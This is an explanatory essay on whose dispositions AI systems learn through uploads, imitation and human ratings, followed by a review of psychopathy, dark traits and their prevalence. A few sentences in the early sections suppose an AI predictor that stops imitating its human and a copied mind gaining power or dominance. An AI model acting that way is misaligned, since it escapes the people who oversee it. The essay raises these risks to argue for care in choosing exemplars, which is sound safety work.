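# How common dangerous human dispositions are, and which people AI should learn from

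## How human values reach AI systems

Nobody knows how to write out in full what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should care about, or how it should treat a user who is easy to fool, so developers let it learn values from people. Its character then depends partly on which people it learns from. Most people would probably be acceptable examples. But some have psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, lack of guilt and manipulation, or related traits such as sadism, and a system that learned from them might pick up those traits.

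A human exemplar is a person whose mind, behaviour or judgement an AI system copies or follows. A person can become one in three ways. Engineers could copy the person's brain into software, which would make an upload, though nobody has done this. Developers can train a system to imitate what the person does or writes, which makes the person a demonstrator. They can also ask the person to judge the system's answers and train it to earn better judgements, which makes the person a rater. Developers use demonstrators and raters every day.

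A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way when circumstances allow, even if the person has never yet done so. For example, a man who would drive off after scraping a parked car if nobody saw may go thirty years without scraping a car in an empty street, and during that time his record looks the same as his honest neighbour's. A base rate is the share of a population that has a given property. About one person in ten is left-handed, so someone buying scissors for a colleague they have never met should assume a chance of about 10% that the colleague needs a left-handed pair, and should change that estimate only after learning something about the colleague.

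### Uploads

An upload, which neuroscientists usually call a whole brain emulation, is a working software copy of a particular person's brain. Part of the interest in uploads comes from people who worry about AI. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list among the motives the hope that machines built like human brains would be easier to align with human values. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a similar hope drew him to the subject. The speed of AI development has since made him less sure of it.

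Researchers would first record the living subject's brain activity, using electrodes or, so far only in animals, microscopes that detect the glow of neurons as they fire. After the subject's death, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, image every slice and trace which neurons connect to which. They would then build a model out of digital neurons, each a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing or how strong a given connection is. They would tune these numbers until the model's activity matched the recordings. A simulated or robotic body would provide sensory input and carry out movements.

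Emulating a person would, in principle, copy the whole person. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A faithful emulation of a surgeon would therefore have the surgeon's patience or cruelty as well as the surgical skill. Dearnaley writes in *3. Uploading* that uploads "will have all the same desires and drives as a human".

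Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Most current models leave out the chemical signals that shift a brain between states such as hunger and arousal, and it seems quite possible that a low-detail emulation would reproduce a person's reflexes but not their temper.

Emulating a human brain is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A whole human brain has about 86 billion. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a model with that many neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. But Schons explains that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number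 of connections.

Even much smaller brains are still hard to emulate. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and their wiring has been fully mapped, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doctoral student Davy Deng takes this to mean that wiring alone does not hold enough information. The virtual fly described in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) can find food, groom itself and eat, but it largely lacks learning and internal state.

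Stanford University has a newer project to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and use it to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Non-invasive scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the result will not be an upload of any participant. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

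### Demonstrators

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behaviour or writing an AI system learns to imitate. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) describes this method, imitation learning, as collecting a dataset of what a human did in various circumstances, then training a model to predict the human's actions from the circumstances. Once the predictions are good, the model can act on them.

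For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the action is the next word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it slightly towards the word the writer used. This happens trillions of times. Developers then usually train the model on a smaller set of questions paired with the answers a good assistant would give, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

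Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, indicates who the demonstrators are. The training text comes to more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes web pages, licensed datasets, printed works, chats from users who gave permission, and synthetic text from other AI models. A great many people who have posted in public may therefore be demonstrators in a very small way, and no one chose them for their character. Anthropic does filter out illegal content, but the filter checks the text, not its author.

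Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. A writer who hides his cruelty, for example, leaves little of it in the diary for the model to imitate. But the model still has to fill in what he would do in situations the diary doesn't cover, and the behavior it fills in may be worse or better than his own.

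Wyeth discusses a more worrying version of this, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predicting a person is harder than being that person, because the person only has to do one thing next, while the predictor must assign a probability to everything they might do. A very good predictor might therefore contain something cleverer than the person and quite unlike them, which might not keep imitating them if circumstances changed. Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks this is an ordinary engineering problem. He suggests also giving the predictor recordings from the person's brain, which would make the prediction much easier.

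A model trained on the whole web does not imitate any one person. It can continue a letter written by a saint or by a swindler, and its later training determines which of them it behaves like.

### Raters

A rater scores or compares an AI system's outputs so that training can favour the preferred ones. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model.

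The reward model is a second AI system, and its job is to stand in for the raters. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the reward model learns to give each answer a score, *r*. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices. The language model can then write millions of answers with no human watching, and the training procedure shifts it towards those that score well.

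In a lecture, Lambert asks whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to decide between a good and a bad example. For many tasks, deciding is pretty clearly easier, which is a reason not to simply ask people to write good answers. For example, plenty of people who couldn't write either of two poems can tell which one is better.

Preference data copies the least from the people who provide it. Lambert calls it a proxy, which developers use because they cannot specify precisely what people want from a model. Each rater contributes only a series of judgments, which the reward model combines with everyone else's. These judgments reflect what the rater likes in an assistant, which can be very different from how the rater behaves, so a habitual liar may well prefer an assistant that tells him the truth.

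Human values already reach AI systems through raters. The text used to train Claude Opus 5 includes preference data. The system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's published report on the model and its testing, describes workers supplied by outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in a passage reproduced by the policy archive ConductAtlas. Anthropic also uses a written constitution, a statement of how the model should behave, which makes the model's behavior depend less on individual raters.

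Other designs would give individual people far more influence. In iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training very capable systems, a person works with AI assistants to produce better answers than the person could alone, and a new model learns to reproduce those answers. The new model then becomes the assistant, and the cycle repeats. A single person or a small jury could end up steering the whole process.

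The routes overlap. Dearnaley imagines an "upload" that is a language model pretrained on data from humanity in general and then fine-tuned on a large amount of data about one individual. That person is a demonstrator, because the model is trained on data about them. Whether the model also counts as a copy of them depends on how it behaves in situations the data never covered.

### The case for caring who they are

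Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, come closest to making the argument that ties all this together. Their main subject is dictators, but they apply the same reasoning to AI. They want screening for "malevolent" traits in the first people to become uploads and in any "human-in-the-loop" whose feedback trains a powerful system. Spelled out, the argument runs:

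1. Copying passes on dispositions as well as skills.
2. A non-trivial share of people have dangerous dispositions.
3. Ordinary selection does not remove these people, and may attract them.
4. A copied mind can gain scale or power that makes rare cases matter.

Therefore it matters which people AI systems copy.

**Copying passes on dispositions.** This premise would be false if copying preserved a person's skills but not their character. An upload might start with its original's motives and then lose them. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* expresses doubt that human motives would last in so strange an environment, and Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original over time unless someone takes steps to prevent it. An AI trained to imitate a person might learn their manner but not the dispositions behind it. Later training might also overwrite dispositions learned from the early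 training text, though *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding favourable writing about AI to that text leaves a model better aligned. The premise could also hold for uploads but fail for models trained on human ratings, since an upload would copy much more of a person than ratings do.

**A non-trivial share of people have dangerous dispositions.** Dearnaley says in passing that a few percent of people are psychopaths without a working conscience. The premise would fail if the true share were negligible, or if people with these traits did no more harm than anyone else. It would also fail if situations almost entirely determined behaviour, because then people would have no lasting dangerous dispositions. Althaus and Baumann treat the traits as a continuum on which mild cases are common, so any figure depends on the cutoff.

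**Ordinary selection does not remove them.** Ordinary selection means hiring, promotion, reputation, volunteering, having money, or just being nearby (the MRI scan behind the Fudan model was of one of its own authors). It can be compared with a lottery. Althaus and Baumann observe that if a country filled its offices by drawing names at random, officeholders would be as likely to be malevolent as the general population. The premise is false if ordinary selection reliably picks fewer malevolent people than a lottery would. Althaus and Baumann suspect that competition for power picks more, because people with dark traits want power more and the most dangerous of them take care not to look dangerous. *Reimagining malevolence* adds that existing tests identify the most visibly harmful people, who may not be the most harmful. These concerns may not apply equally to every route. For example, rating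 chatbot answers for a platform is unlikely to attract people who want power.

**Scale or power makes rare cases matter.** According to Dearnaley, a digital mind can run faster than a biological one, back up and duplicate itself, merge with similar copies, and be upgraded more easily. 80,000 Hours adds that digital people would not age or die, so their values could last for a very long time.

Running many copies of one uploaded person creates a risk that all of them will have a dangerous disposition, which training a model on many people avoids. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred has such a disposition. A model trained on a million demonstrators would almost always learn from about 10,000 people who have it and 990,000 who do not. If one person were instead picked at random, uploaded and copied a million times, there would be a 99% chance that none of the copies had the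 disposition and a 1% chance that all of them did. The average is 1% in both cases.

This premise would be false if copies could never multiply or hold power, for instance because the law prohibited it or required close supervision. It would also matter much less for uploads if other kinds of AI were already in charge when the first upload arrived. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks whether emulation could come soon enough to help during that transition.

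People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what to do. Wyeth is fairly optimistic about uploads. He expects that an emulation of a randomly chosen "psychologically normal human" would want its original to survive, and would protect that person if it ever came to dominate. But limiting the claim to "normal" humans leaves out the people the argument is about. Dearnaley thinks that even the best human upload would be unsafe with superhuman abilities, because people with a conscience still have interests of their own, and power corrupts people who started out decent. If Wyeth is right, keeping out a small minority would solve most of the problem. If Dearnaley is right, it would remove the worst cases, but the ordinary people who remained shouldn't be trusted with that much power either.

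## Psychopathy and the other dark traits

Keeping dangerous people away from AI training requires a way to identify them. The label "psychopath" doesn't reliably do this, because psychologists have used it for several overlapping groups of people, and the standard test can miss a callous person who has good self-control. Psychopathy is also only one of the "dark traits", which include Machiavellianism, narcissism, sadism and spitefulness.

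### Three accounts of psychopathy

The modern idea of psychopathy comes largely from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) described hospital patients he had seen. They seemed charming, intelligent and calm at first, but over time proved to be deceitful, irresponsible, remorseless and unable to love. Cleckley gave 16 criteria for recognising them. According to Noba's online textbook chapter *Psychopathy*, he did not think they were especially cruel or violent. Most of the harm they did came from impulsive selfishness, and some had careers as professors, doctors or businessmen.

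The psychologist Robert Hare drew on Cleckley's work to make the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), now the standard test in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), so the total runs from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items form four groups, called facets, which make up two factors. *Rational, emotional, or both?* lists them as follows:

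| Factor | Facet | Items | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: callous and manipulative | Interpersonal | Charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation | 8 |
| 1: callous and manipulative | Affective | No remorse, shallow emotions, no empathy, blaming others | 8 |
| 2: impulsive and antisocial | Lifestyle | Boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, no realistic goals | 10 |
| 2: impulsive and antisocial | Antisocial | Poor self-control, childhood misconduct, juvenile crime, breaking parole, many types of crime | 10 |

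The other two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, count only towards the total score. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, though *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* gives 25 for European countries.

The two factors correlate at about 0.5. If scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who were above average on one factor would be above average on the other, so many people have one side of psychopathy without much of the other. High scores on factor 1 go with narcissism and planned aggression, and high scores on factor 2 go with drug problems and impulsive aggression. Hare developed the test on prisoners, and *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021) notes that the test gives crime more weight than Cleckley did.

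In 2009 the psychologists Patrick, Fowles and Krueger proposed dividing psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness is social confidence, calm under stress and a taste for adventure. Meanness is a lack of empathy, contempt for others and a readiness to exploit them. Disinhibition is impulsiveness and trouble controlling one's emotions. Cleckley's patients were mainly bold and disinhibited, while the PCL-R mostly picks out people who are mean and disinhibited.

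Boldness on its own is associated with greater well-being and less anxiety, and it may partly reflect weak fear reactions. Most people blink harder at a sudden noise when they are looking at a frightening picture. In one experiment that Noba describes, 17 prisoners who scored high on both PCL-R factors lacked this reaction, unlike 18 who scored high only on the antisocial factor. It was also missing in the boldest tenth of a sample of 307 young men who were not prisoners. These groups are small, but the results suggest that the two sides of psychopathy have different causes.

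Under the three-part model, a person counts as psychopathic if they are high in disinhibition and also in boldness or meanness. Noba leaves open whether to count someone who is bold and mean but self-controlled, such as the ruthless executive Michael Douglas played in the film *Wall Street*. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* mentions concerns about whether the items in the model's questionnaires really fall into the three groups.

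The DSM, psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy. Its closest equivalent is antisocial personality disorder (ASPD). ASPD replaced a description like Cleckley's in the manual's third edition because psychiatrists wanted symptoms they could agree on. The diagnosis relies on a record of behaviour, such as fighting, lying and stealing in childhood, and breaking rules as an adult. *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (Berg, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes psychopathy as largely a matter of personality and ASPD as largely one of behaviour.

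Most people with ASPD are not psychopaths. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) uses a conservative estimate that a third of them are high in psychopathic traits. The share depends on the sample and the cut-off. In *A prospective, longitudinal, study of men with borderline personality disorder*, 12% of 49 men with ASPD scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, compared with more than a third of 25 men who also had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships. Chinchilla and colleagues add that a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not have ASPD.

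### The other dark traits

Machiavellianism is a manipulative way of dealing with people, based on cynicism about them and a flexible attitude to morality. Narcissism is an exaggerated sense of one's own importance, usually with a strong need for admiration. Psychologists call these two traits and psychopathy the "dark triad". With sadism, or pleasure in other people's suffering, they make up the "dark tetrad". Spitefulness is a willingness to harm someone else even when doing so also harms oneself.

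Suppose five people each spread a false rumour about a colleague. The one high in psychopathy does it on a whim and hardly notices that it hurt her. The Machiavellian wants her job and doesn't care that the rumour will hurt her. The narcissist is angry that she received praise he thought he deserved. The sadist looks forward to seeing her upset. The spiteful person spreads the rumour even though he expects to lose his own job when people find out who started it.

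Real people mix these motives, and someone high in one dark trait tends to be high in the others.

### The Dark Factor

*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) explains this overlap by a single underlying disposition, the Dark Factor or D. It defines D as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", along with beliefs that justify doing so. Utility can be money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority. The justifying belief might be that the world is a jungle, or that stupid people deserve what they get.

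The idea copies the general factor of intelligence, *g*, which psychologists inferred from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. To look for D, the same three researchers took 93 questionnaire items about nine traits: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement (habits of thought that let a person behave badly without distress), narcissism, entitlement, psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. They then fitted what statisticians call a bifactor model, which splits each answer into three parts:

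answer = (a × D) + (b × the specific trait) + noise

For example, one item in the spitefulness questionnaire is about whether respondents would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two. The answer may depend partly on D and partly on something specific to spitefulness. The fitting procedure chooses *a* and *b* for every item to reproduce the correlations between all the answers. If the nine traits had nothing in common, the values of *a* would be close to zero, but most were well above that.

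In 2019 the team repeated the exercise with a larger set of traits and far more people, mostly volunteers who had read about D in the news. Among 74,477 of them, one factor accounted for 27% of the variation in answers to 162 items, and thirteen others accounted for 1% to 3% each. The team eventually shortened the set to questionnaires of 70, 35 and 16 items.

Some of the items they dropped were about psychopathic recklessness, such as whether the person avoids dangerous situations, because these were only weakly related to the rest. In *On the (number of) aversive traits*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) likewise treat disinhibition as not dark in itself. They estimated D from 16 traits in 1,676 people and checked how well smaller sets of traits could stand in for all 16. Almost any six did very well. The dark triad and the dark tetrad each correlated at 0.85 with the full version, a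 little worse than a typical set of three or four traits. This was apparently because the narcissism measure was mostly about wanting admiration, which a person can want without wanting to hurt anyone.

It is less clear that D is a real thing in people's heads, because a general factor summarises correlations, and many small overlapping causes can produce the same correlations as one big cause. *Measuring the dark triad* describes a continuing debate among specialists about bifactor models. D may also not be very new, since Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues found that it shared about 66% of its variance with low scores on Honesty-Humility, a trait in an established model of normal personality. These doubts matter less for choosing whom an AI system should learn from, because a score that sums up someone's willingness to hurt others for their own ends is useful whatever produces it.

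### Malevolence

Malevolence is a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it. These are quite different. Suppose that a person gives their own well-being a weight of 1 when deciding what to do, and gives a stranger's well-being a weight of *w*. They will do something if

own gain + (w × stranger's gain) > 0

Most people presumably have a *w* above zero, and will go to a little trouble to spare a stranger a lot of pain. Someone with a *w* of zero fails to value the stranger's well-being, and will hurt the stranger whenever they benefit from it, but not otherwise. Someone with a negative *w* disvalues the stranger's well-being, and will hurt the stranger even if they gain nothing else from it. A person who really would take one punch to give an enemy two must have a *w* below −0.5 for that enemy, since −1 + (w × −2) is above zero only then.

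Moshagen and colleagues tested for negative weights with real money. Participants divided points between themselves and a stranger, and some choices let them give up part of their own payment to reduce the stranger's by more. People with higher D scores tended to do this more.

Malevolence is broader than D because it doesn't require beliefs that justify what a person does. Althaus and Baumann use the word more narrowly, for people with clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark tetrad traits. Flattering a boss or enjoying a minor mishap of a politician one dislikes would not be enough.

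### A continuum or a category

Psychopathy could be a category, like pregnancy, where a person is either pregnant or not. It could also be a continuum, like height, where "tall" describes people above some point. Psychologists have statistical methods for finding out which it is.

One of these methods can be illustrated by sorting a mixed group of cats and dogs by weight. The lightest animals are all cats and the heaviest are all dogs, so among the lightest, or among the heaviest, there is little correlation between barking and fetching sticks. In the middle are small dogs and large cats, and there the animals that bark are also the ones that fetch. The correlation therefore peaks in the middle, which suggests that there are two kinds of animal. If the animals differed only by degree, the correlation would be about the same at every weight.

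Edens, Marcus and Lilienfeld, in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, applied several such methods to the PCL-R scores of 876 people and found no compelling evidence that psychopathy is a distinct category. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* describes other evidence that it is a continuum. For example, PCL-R scores are related to scores on tests of psychopathic traits in ordinary people, and psychopathy fits into the standard five-factor model of normal personality.

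*The 'antisocial' person* describes earlier Canadian research that did find a distinct category among mentally disordered offenders. But the category showed up in factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial side, and other researchers later questioned the methods. So callousness seems quite likely to be a matter of degree. Even if there is a distinct type of chronic offender, it isn't the type people usually have in mind when they worry about psychopaths in power.

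Psychopathy is therefore a matter of degree, like height. Someone who scores 27 on the PCL-R is a psychopath by the European cut-off but not by the usual one. That person has more in common with someone who scores 31 than with someone who scores 5. A cut-off can still be useful, but excluding everyone above it leaves many people just below it who are nearly as callous.

### Callous people with self-control

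Althaus and Baumann argue that people high on factor 1 and low on factor 2 are probably more dangerous than people high on both. Factor 1 covers cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, while factor 2 covers impulsiveness and lack of realistic goals, which tend to hinder a long campaign for power. They also argue that doctors and courts are least likely to notice these people. A diagnosis usually follows a crime or a crisis that sends a person to a therapist, and someone callous but well organised can avoid both.

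The scoring of the PCL-R supports the part about diagnosis. A diagnosis of psychopathy takes 30 points, and factor 1, which covers callousness and manipulation, is worth at most 16. Someone with full marks on factor 1 and on the two items outside the factors has 20 points and still needs 10 from the impulsive and antisocial items in factor 2. Someone with full marks on factor 2 and those two items has 24 and needs only 6 from factor 1. A moderately callous criminal can therefore be diagnosed as a psychopath when an extremely callous lawyer is not.

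Research on "successful psychopathy" examines whether such people do well in life. According to *Dangerously Intelligent*, many studies link the impulsive side of psychopathy to less success, while the callous side has either no link with success or a positive one. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* raises the possibility that some people with psychopathic tendencies have a compensating ability to override their antisocial impulses. Chinchilla and colleagues say that many people with psychopathic features rarely encounter the criminal justice system, and that some get by for years while harming the people around them.

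Evidence from business and politics is harder to interpret. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* describes a survey of 3,388 people in which managers had higher levels of psychopathic traits than people in other jobs. But the questionnaire also measured boldness, so the managers may have been more confident rather than more callous. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* cites research that found a moderate correlation between psychopathy and entrepreneurial activity, but only weak support for the stereotype of the corporate psychopath.

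Noba describes a study of former US presidents that used historians' ratings of their personalities. Bolder presidents got better marks for leadership and handling crises, while those higher in "self-centred impulsivity" were more likely to abuse their power or face impeachment proceedings. This second finding is not clear evidence against Althaus and Baumann, who worry about people who are both callous and self-controlled. The scale for self-centred impulsivity also covers selfishness and exploiting people, so a high score could reflect those traits or impulsivity. The study also did not pick out presidents who were callous and self-controlled.

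There is good evidence that callous, controlled people escape diagnosis. The claim that they are the most dangerous is plausible but mostly untested, because much of the research is on prisoners. Who is most dangerous also depends on how people gain power. Rising to the top of a government takes patience, but a person whom engineers chose for brain uploading might get great power without working for it. An impulsive, callous person could then be just as dangerous as a controlled one.

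### Hard cases

The definitions come apart when applied to particular people.

An impulsive man steals cars, drinks and gets into fights, and feels terrible afterwards about the people he has hurt. He may well meet the criteria for ASPD. But he would score low on factor 1, and under the three-part model disinhibition without boldness or meanness is not psychopathy. He isn't malevolent either, since he values other people's well-being, though not enough to stop him at the time. He would be a poor person to copy, mainly because of his weak self-control.

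A charming, controlled manipulator takes credit for her colleagues' work and turns them against each other, but has never broken a law. She is high in Machiavellianism and probably in D. She would not meet the criteria for ASPD and would score well below 30 on the PCL-R, and the three-part model doesn't settle her case. She clearly meets the definition of malevolence, so that definition is a better guide here than any of the diagnoses.

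An autistic man may not notice that his friend is upset, but he is sorry and wants to help once she tells him. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has proposed "zero degrees of empathy" as the defining feature of human evil. Althaus and Baumann object that autistic people tend to have less of some kinds of empathy but are no more malevolent than average, while some psychopaths read other people extremely well. Knowing what someone feels and caring about it are different abilities, and a test that didn't separate them could exclude this man and let through a manipulative psychopath who reads people well.

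A sincere fanatic would happily die for his cause and wants its enemies to suffer. D fits him awkwardly because he may want nothing for himself, but he is malevolent towards his enemies. Althaus and Baumann note that dark traits are associated with support for political violence, so a test for these traits would catch some fanatics. It might not catch an inquisitor who burns a heretic to save the heretic's soul. The inquisitor may value his victim's well-being very highly but be badly wrong about what it consists of, in which case keeping out malevolent people would not exclude him.

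A callous person may dislike being callous. For example, a woman might feel nothing when a friend cries but wish she did, so she works out what would help and does it. She would get some points on the affective items of the PCL-R, but her D score might be low, because she doesn't hurt people to get what she wants. She values her friend's well-being if valuing something means acting to protect it, but not if it means having a feeling about it. An AI system that imitated her behaviour would learn to be kind. An upload of her would also lack the feeling, and would be safe only as long as it kept her resolve to make up for it.

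## How common these dispositions are

Published estimates of the share of adults who are psychopaths range from about 0.1% to 21%. Most of this variation comes from whom researchers test and how high a score they require to call someone a psychopath. Psychopathic traits probably differ much less between the groups studied than the estimates do.

### The pooled estimate

The most complete count is *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Ana Sanz-García and three colleagues. They found only 15 studies that gave a rate of psychopathy among adults outside prisons and clinics. These covered 11,497 people in 16 samples, all in Western countries. The pooled rate was 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 7.9%, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data.

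Single samples ran from 0% to 21%, and by the team's calculation only about 3% of the variation between samples was due to chance. An average of such different numbers may not describe any real group of people, so the breakdown is more useful than the total:

| Samples | Rate of psychopathy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other tests | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
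| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |
| Community adults | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workers in organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

Seven of the 16 samples were of students, so the 4.5% partly reflects their scores. It isn't clear why students scored so much higher than other adults. What they study may matter, since the meta-analysis cites research in which business students scored higher than psychology students on all four facets of psychopathy. The community figure of 1.9% is probably a better guide to adults in general.

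The choice of test seems to make an even bigger difference. The PCL-R and its short version rely on a trained assessor, while most of the other studies used questionnaires that people filled in about themselves. But the studies that used questionnaires also tended to test different kinds of people. When the team analysed the type of test and the type of sample together, only the type of sample still had a statistically significant effect, though the type of test came very close. With 16 samples, the two effects are hard to separate.

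The 12.9% for organisations is the most striking number in the table and the least reliable. It comes from three studies with only 668 people in total, including managers, advertising workers and people who buy supplies for companies. The interval around it runs from about 3% to about 25%, so the true rate could be unremarkable or alarming.

### Surveys of ordinary adults

A survey of British households gave a much lower figure than the pooled one. Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population*, assessed 638 people aged 16 to 74 with a 12-item short version of the PCL-R. They estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 0.6%, with an interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. Since 0.6% of that sample is about four people, two more or two fewer would have changed the estimate a lot.

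The figure is this low even with a lenient cut-off of 13 points, which other researchers often treat as a milder, "subclinical" level. The usual cut-off for psychopathy on the short version is 18.

A household survey also leaves out prisoners, among whom psychopathy is far more common. In the North American prison samples in the PCL-R manual, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women scored 30 or more. But prisoners are too few to change the overall rate much. If one adult in 150 is in prison, roughly the American figure, and 16% of prisoners are psychopaths, including them adds about 0.1 percentage points.

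Even if fewer than 1% of people have a dangerous disposition, they can do a large part of the harm. Chinchilla and colleagues cite a British finding that psychopaths made up 0.7% of the population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share. This is a little circular, because scores on the PCL-R and its short version depend partly on antisocial behaviour.

*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author as the meta-analysis, used the answers of 682 adults to a 240-item personality questionnaire. Psychology students recruited them from their own relatives and friends, so the sample was not random, though its mix of ages and sexes was close to Spain's.

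The questionnaire measures 30 narrow traits, such as altruism, modesty and self-discipline. The team turned six definitions of psychopathy into lists of these traits. A person matched a list on a trait if they scored at least one standard deviation from the average in the psychopathic direction. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and on a bell curve about 16% of people score that far from the average in a given direction. Under most of the definitions, someone who matched on about three-quarters of the listed traits counted as a psychopath.

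The six definitions gave rates between 0% and 1%, with an average of 0.55%. When the team required only about 60% of the traits, the average rose to 1.65%. With this lower threshold, the definition based on boldness, meanness and disinhibition gave 4.2%.

Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that warnings about very large numbers of psychopaths are alarmist. They may be right, but their rule almost guarantees that psychopaths will be rare. Their version of the PCL-R, for example, requires at least 9 traits out of 12. If the traits were unrelated, fewer than one person in 100,000 would have that many. The traits tend to occur together, so about three people in the sample qualified, but a person could be very callous and still have fewer than 9.

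Rates of antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) offer a rough check, because researchers have measured them in much larger surveys. In one very large American survey, 3.8% of adults met the criteria, compared with 0.6% in other surveys in the United States and Britain. If a third of these people are high in psychopathic traits, as Chinchilla and colleagues assume, the rate of psychopathy is between 0.2% and 1.3%. The few psychopaths who don't have ASPD would add a little to that.

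More recent work has not produced a better count. National Elf Service's *A global perspective on personality disorders* describes a worldwide review from December 2025, but the review covers only official psychiatric diagnoses.

### How the cut-off changes the answer

There is some evidence that psychopathy scores follow a bell curve, as heights do. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025) gave a questionnaire on boldness, meanness and disinhibition to 289 people recruited to match the American adult population. The scores were normally distributed. A sample that size can show the shape of the middle of the curve, but not much about the far end, where there would be only a handful of people. A bell curve is also a less safe assumption for the PCL-R, since most ordinary people score very low on it.

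On a bell curve, the share of a group above a cut-off is

share = 1 − Φ(c − m)

Here *c* is the cut-off and *m* is the group's average, both measured in standard deviations above the general population's average. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

For the general population, *m* is zero, so a cut-off that catches 4.5% of people is about 1.70 standard deviations above the average, and one that catches 1.2% is about 2.26 above it. These cut-offs are fairly close together. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, they correspond to heights of about 187 cm and 191 cm. Two researchers could agree on every man's height, and one would still report nearly four times as many tall men as the other because their cut-offs differ by 4 cm.

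Now take a group whose average is half a standard deviation higher than the general population's, so *m* is 0.5. The same cut-offs are now only about 1.20 and 1.76 standard deviations above the group's own average, and they catch about 11.6% and 4% of its members. Other groups work out as follows:

| Group's average, compared with the general population | Above the lower cut-off | Above the higher cut-off |
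|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation lower | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| The same | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| One standard deviation higher | 24.3% | 10.4% |

A difference of half a standard deviation would be hard to notice in everyday life. A typical member of the higher-scoring group scores above 69% of the general population, instead of 50%. The effect is larger at the extremes, where the number of people above the lower cut-off rises by a factor of 2.6 and the number above the higher one more than triples.

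This helps explain the sample with a rate of 21%. Sanz-García and colleagues criticise the researchers behind it for counting everyone who scored more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average as a psychopath. On a bell curve, that rule labels 6.7% of any ordinary population as psychopaths, whatever those people are like. If the researchers measured from the general population's average, a group would reach 21% by scoring about 0.7 standard deviations higher than other people on average. That difference would be real, but much smaller than "one worker in five is a psychopath" suggests.

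### Men, women and occupations
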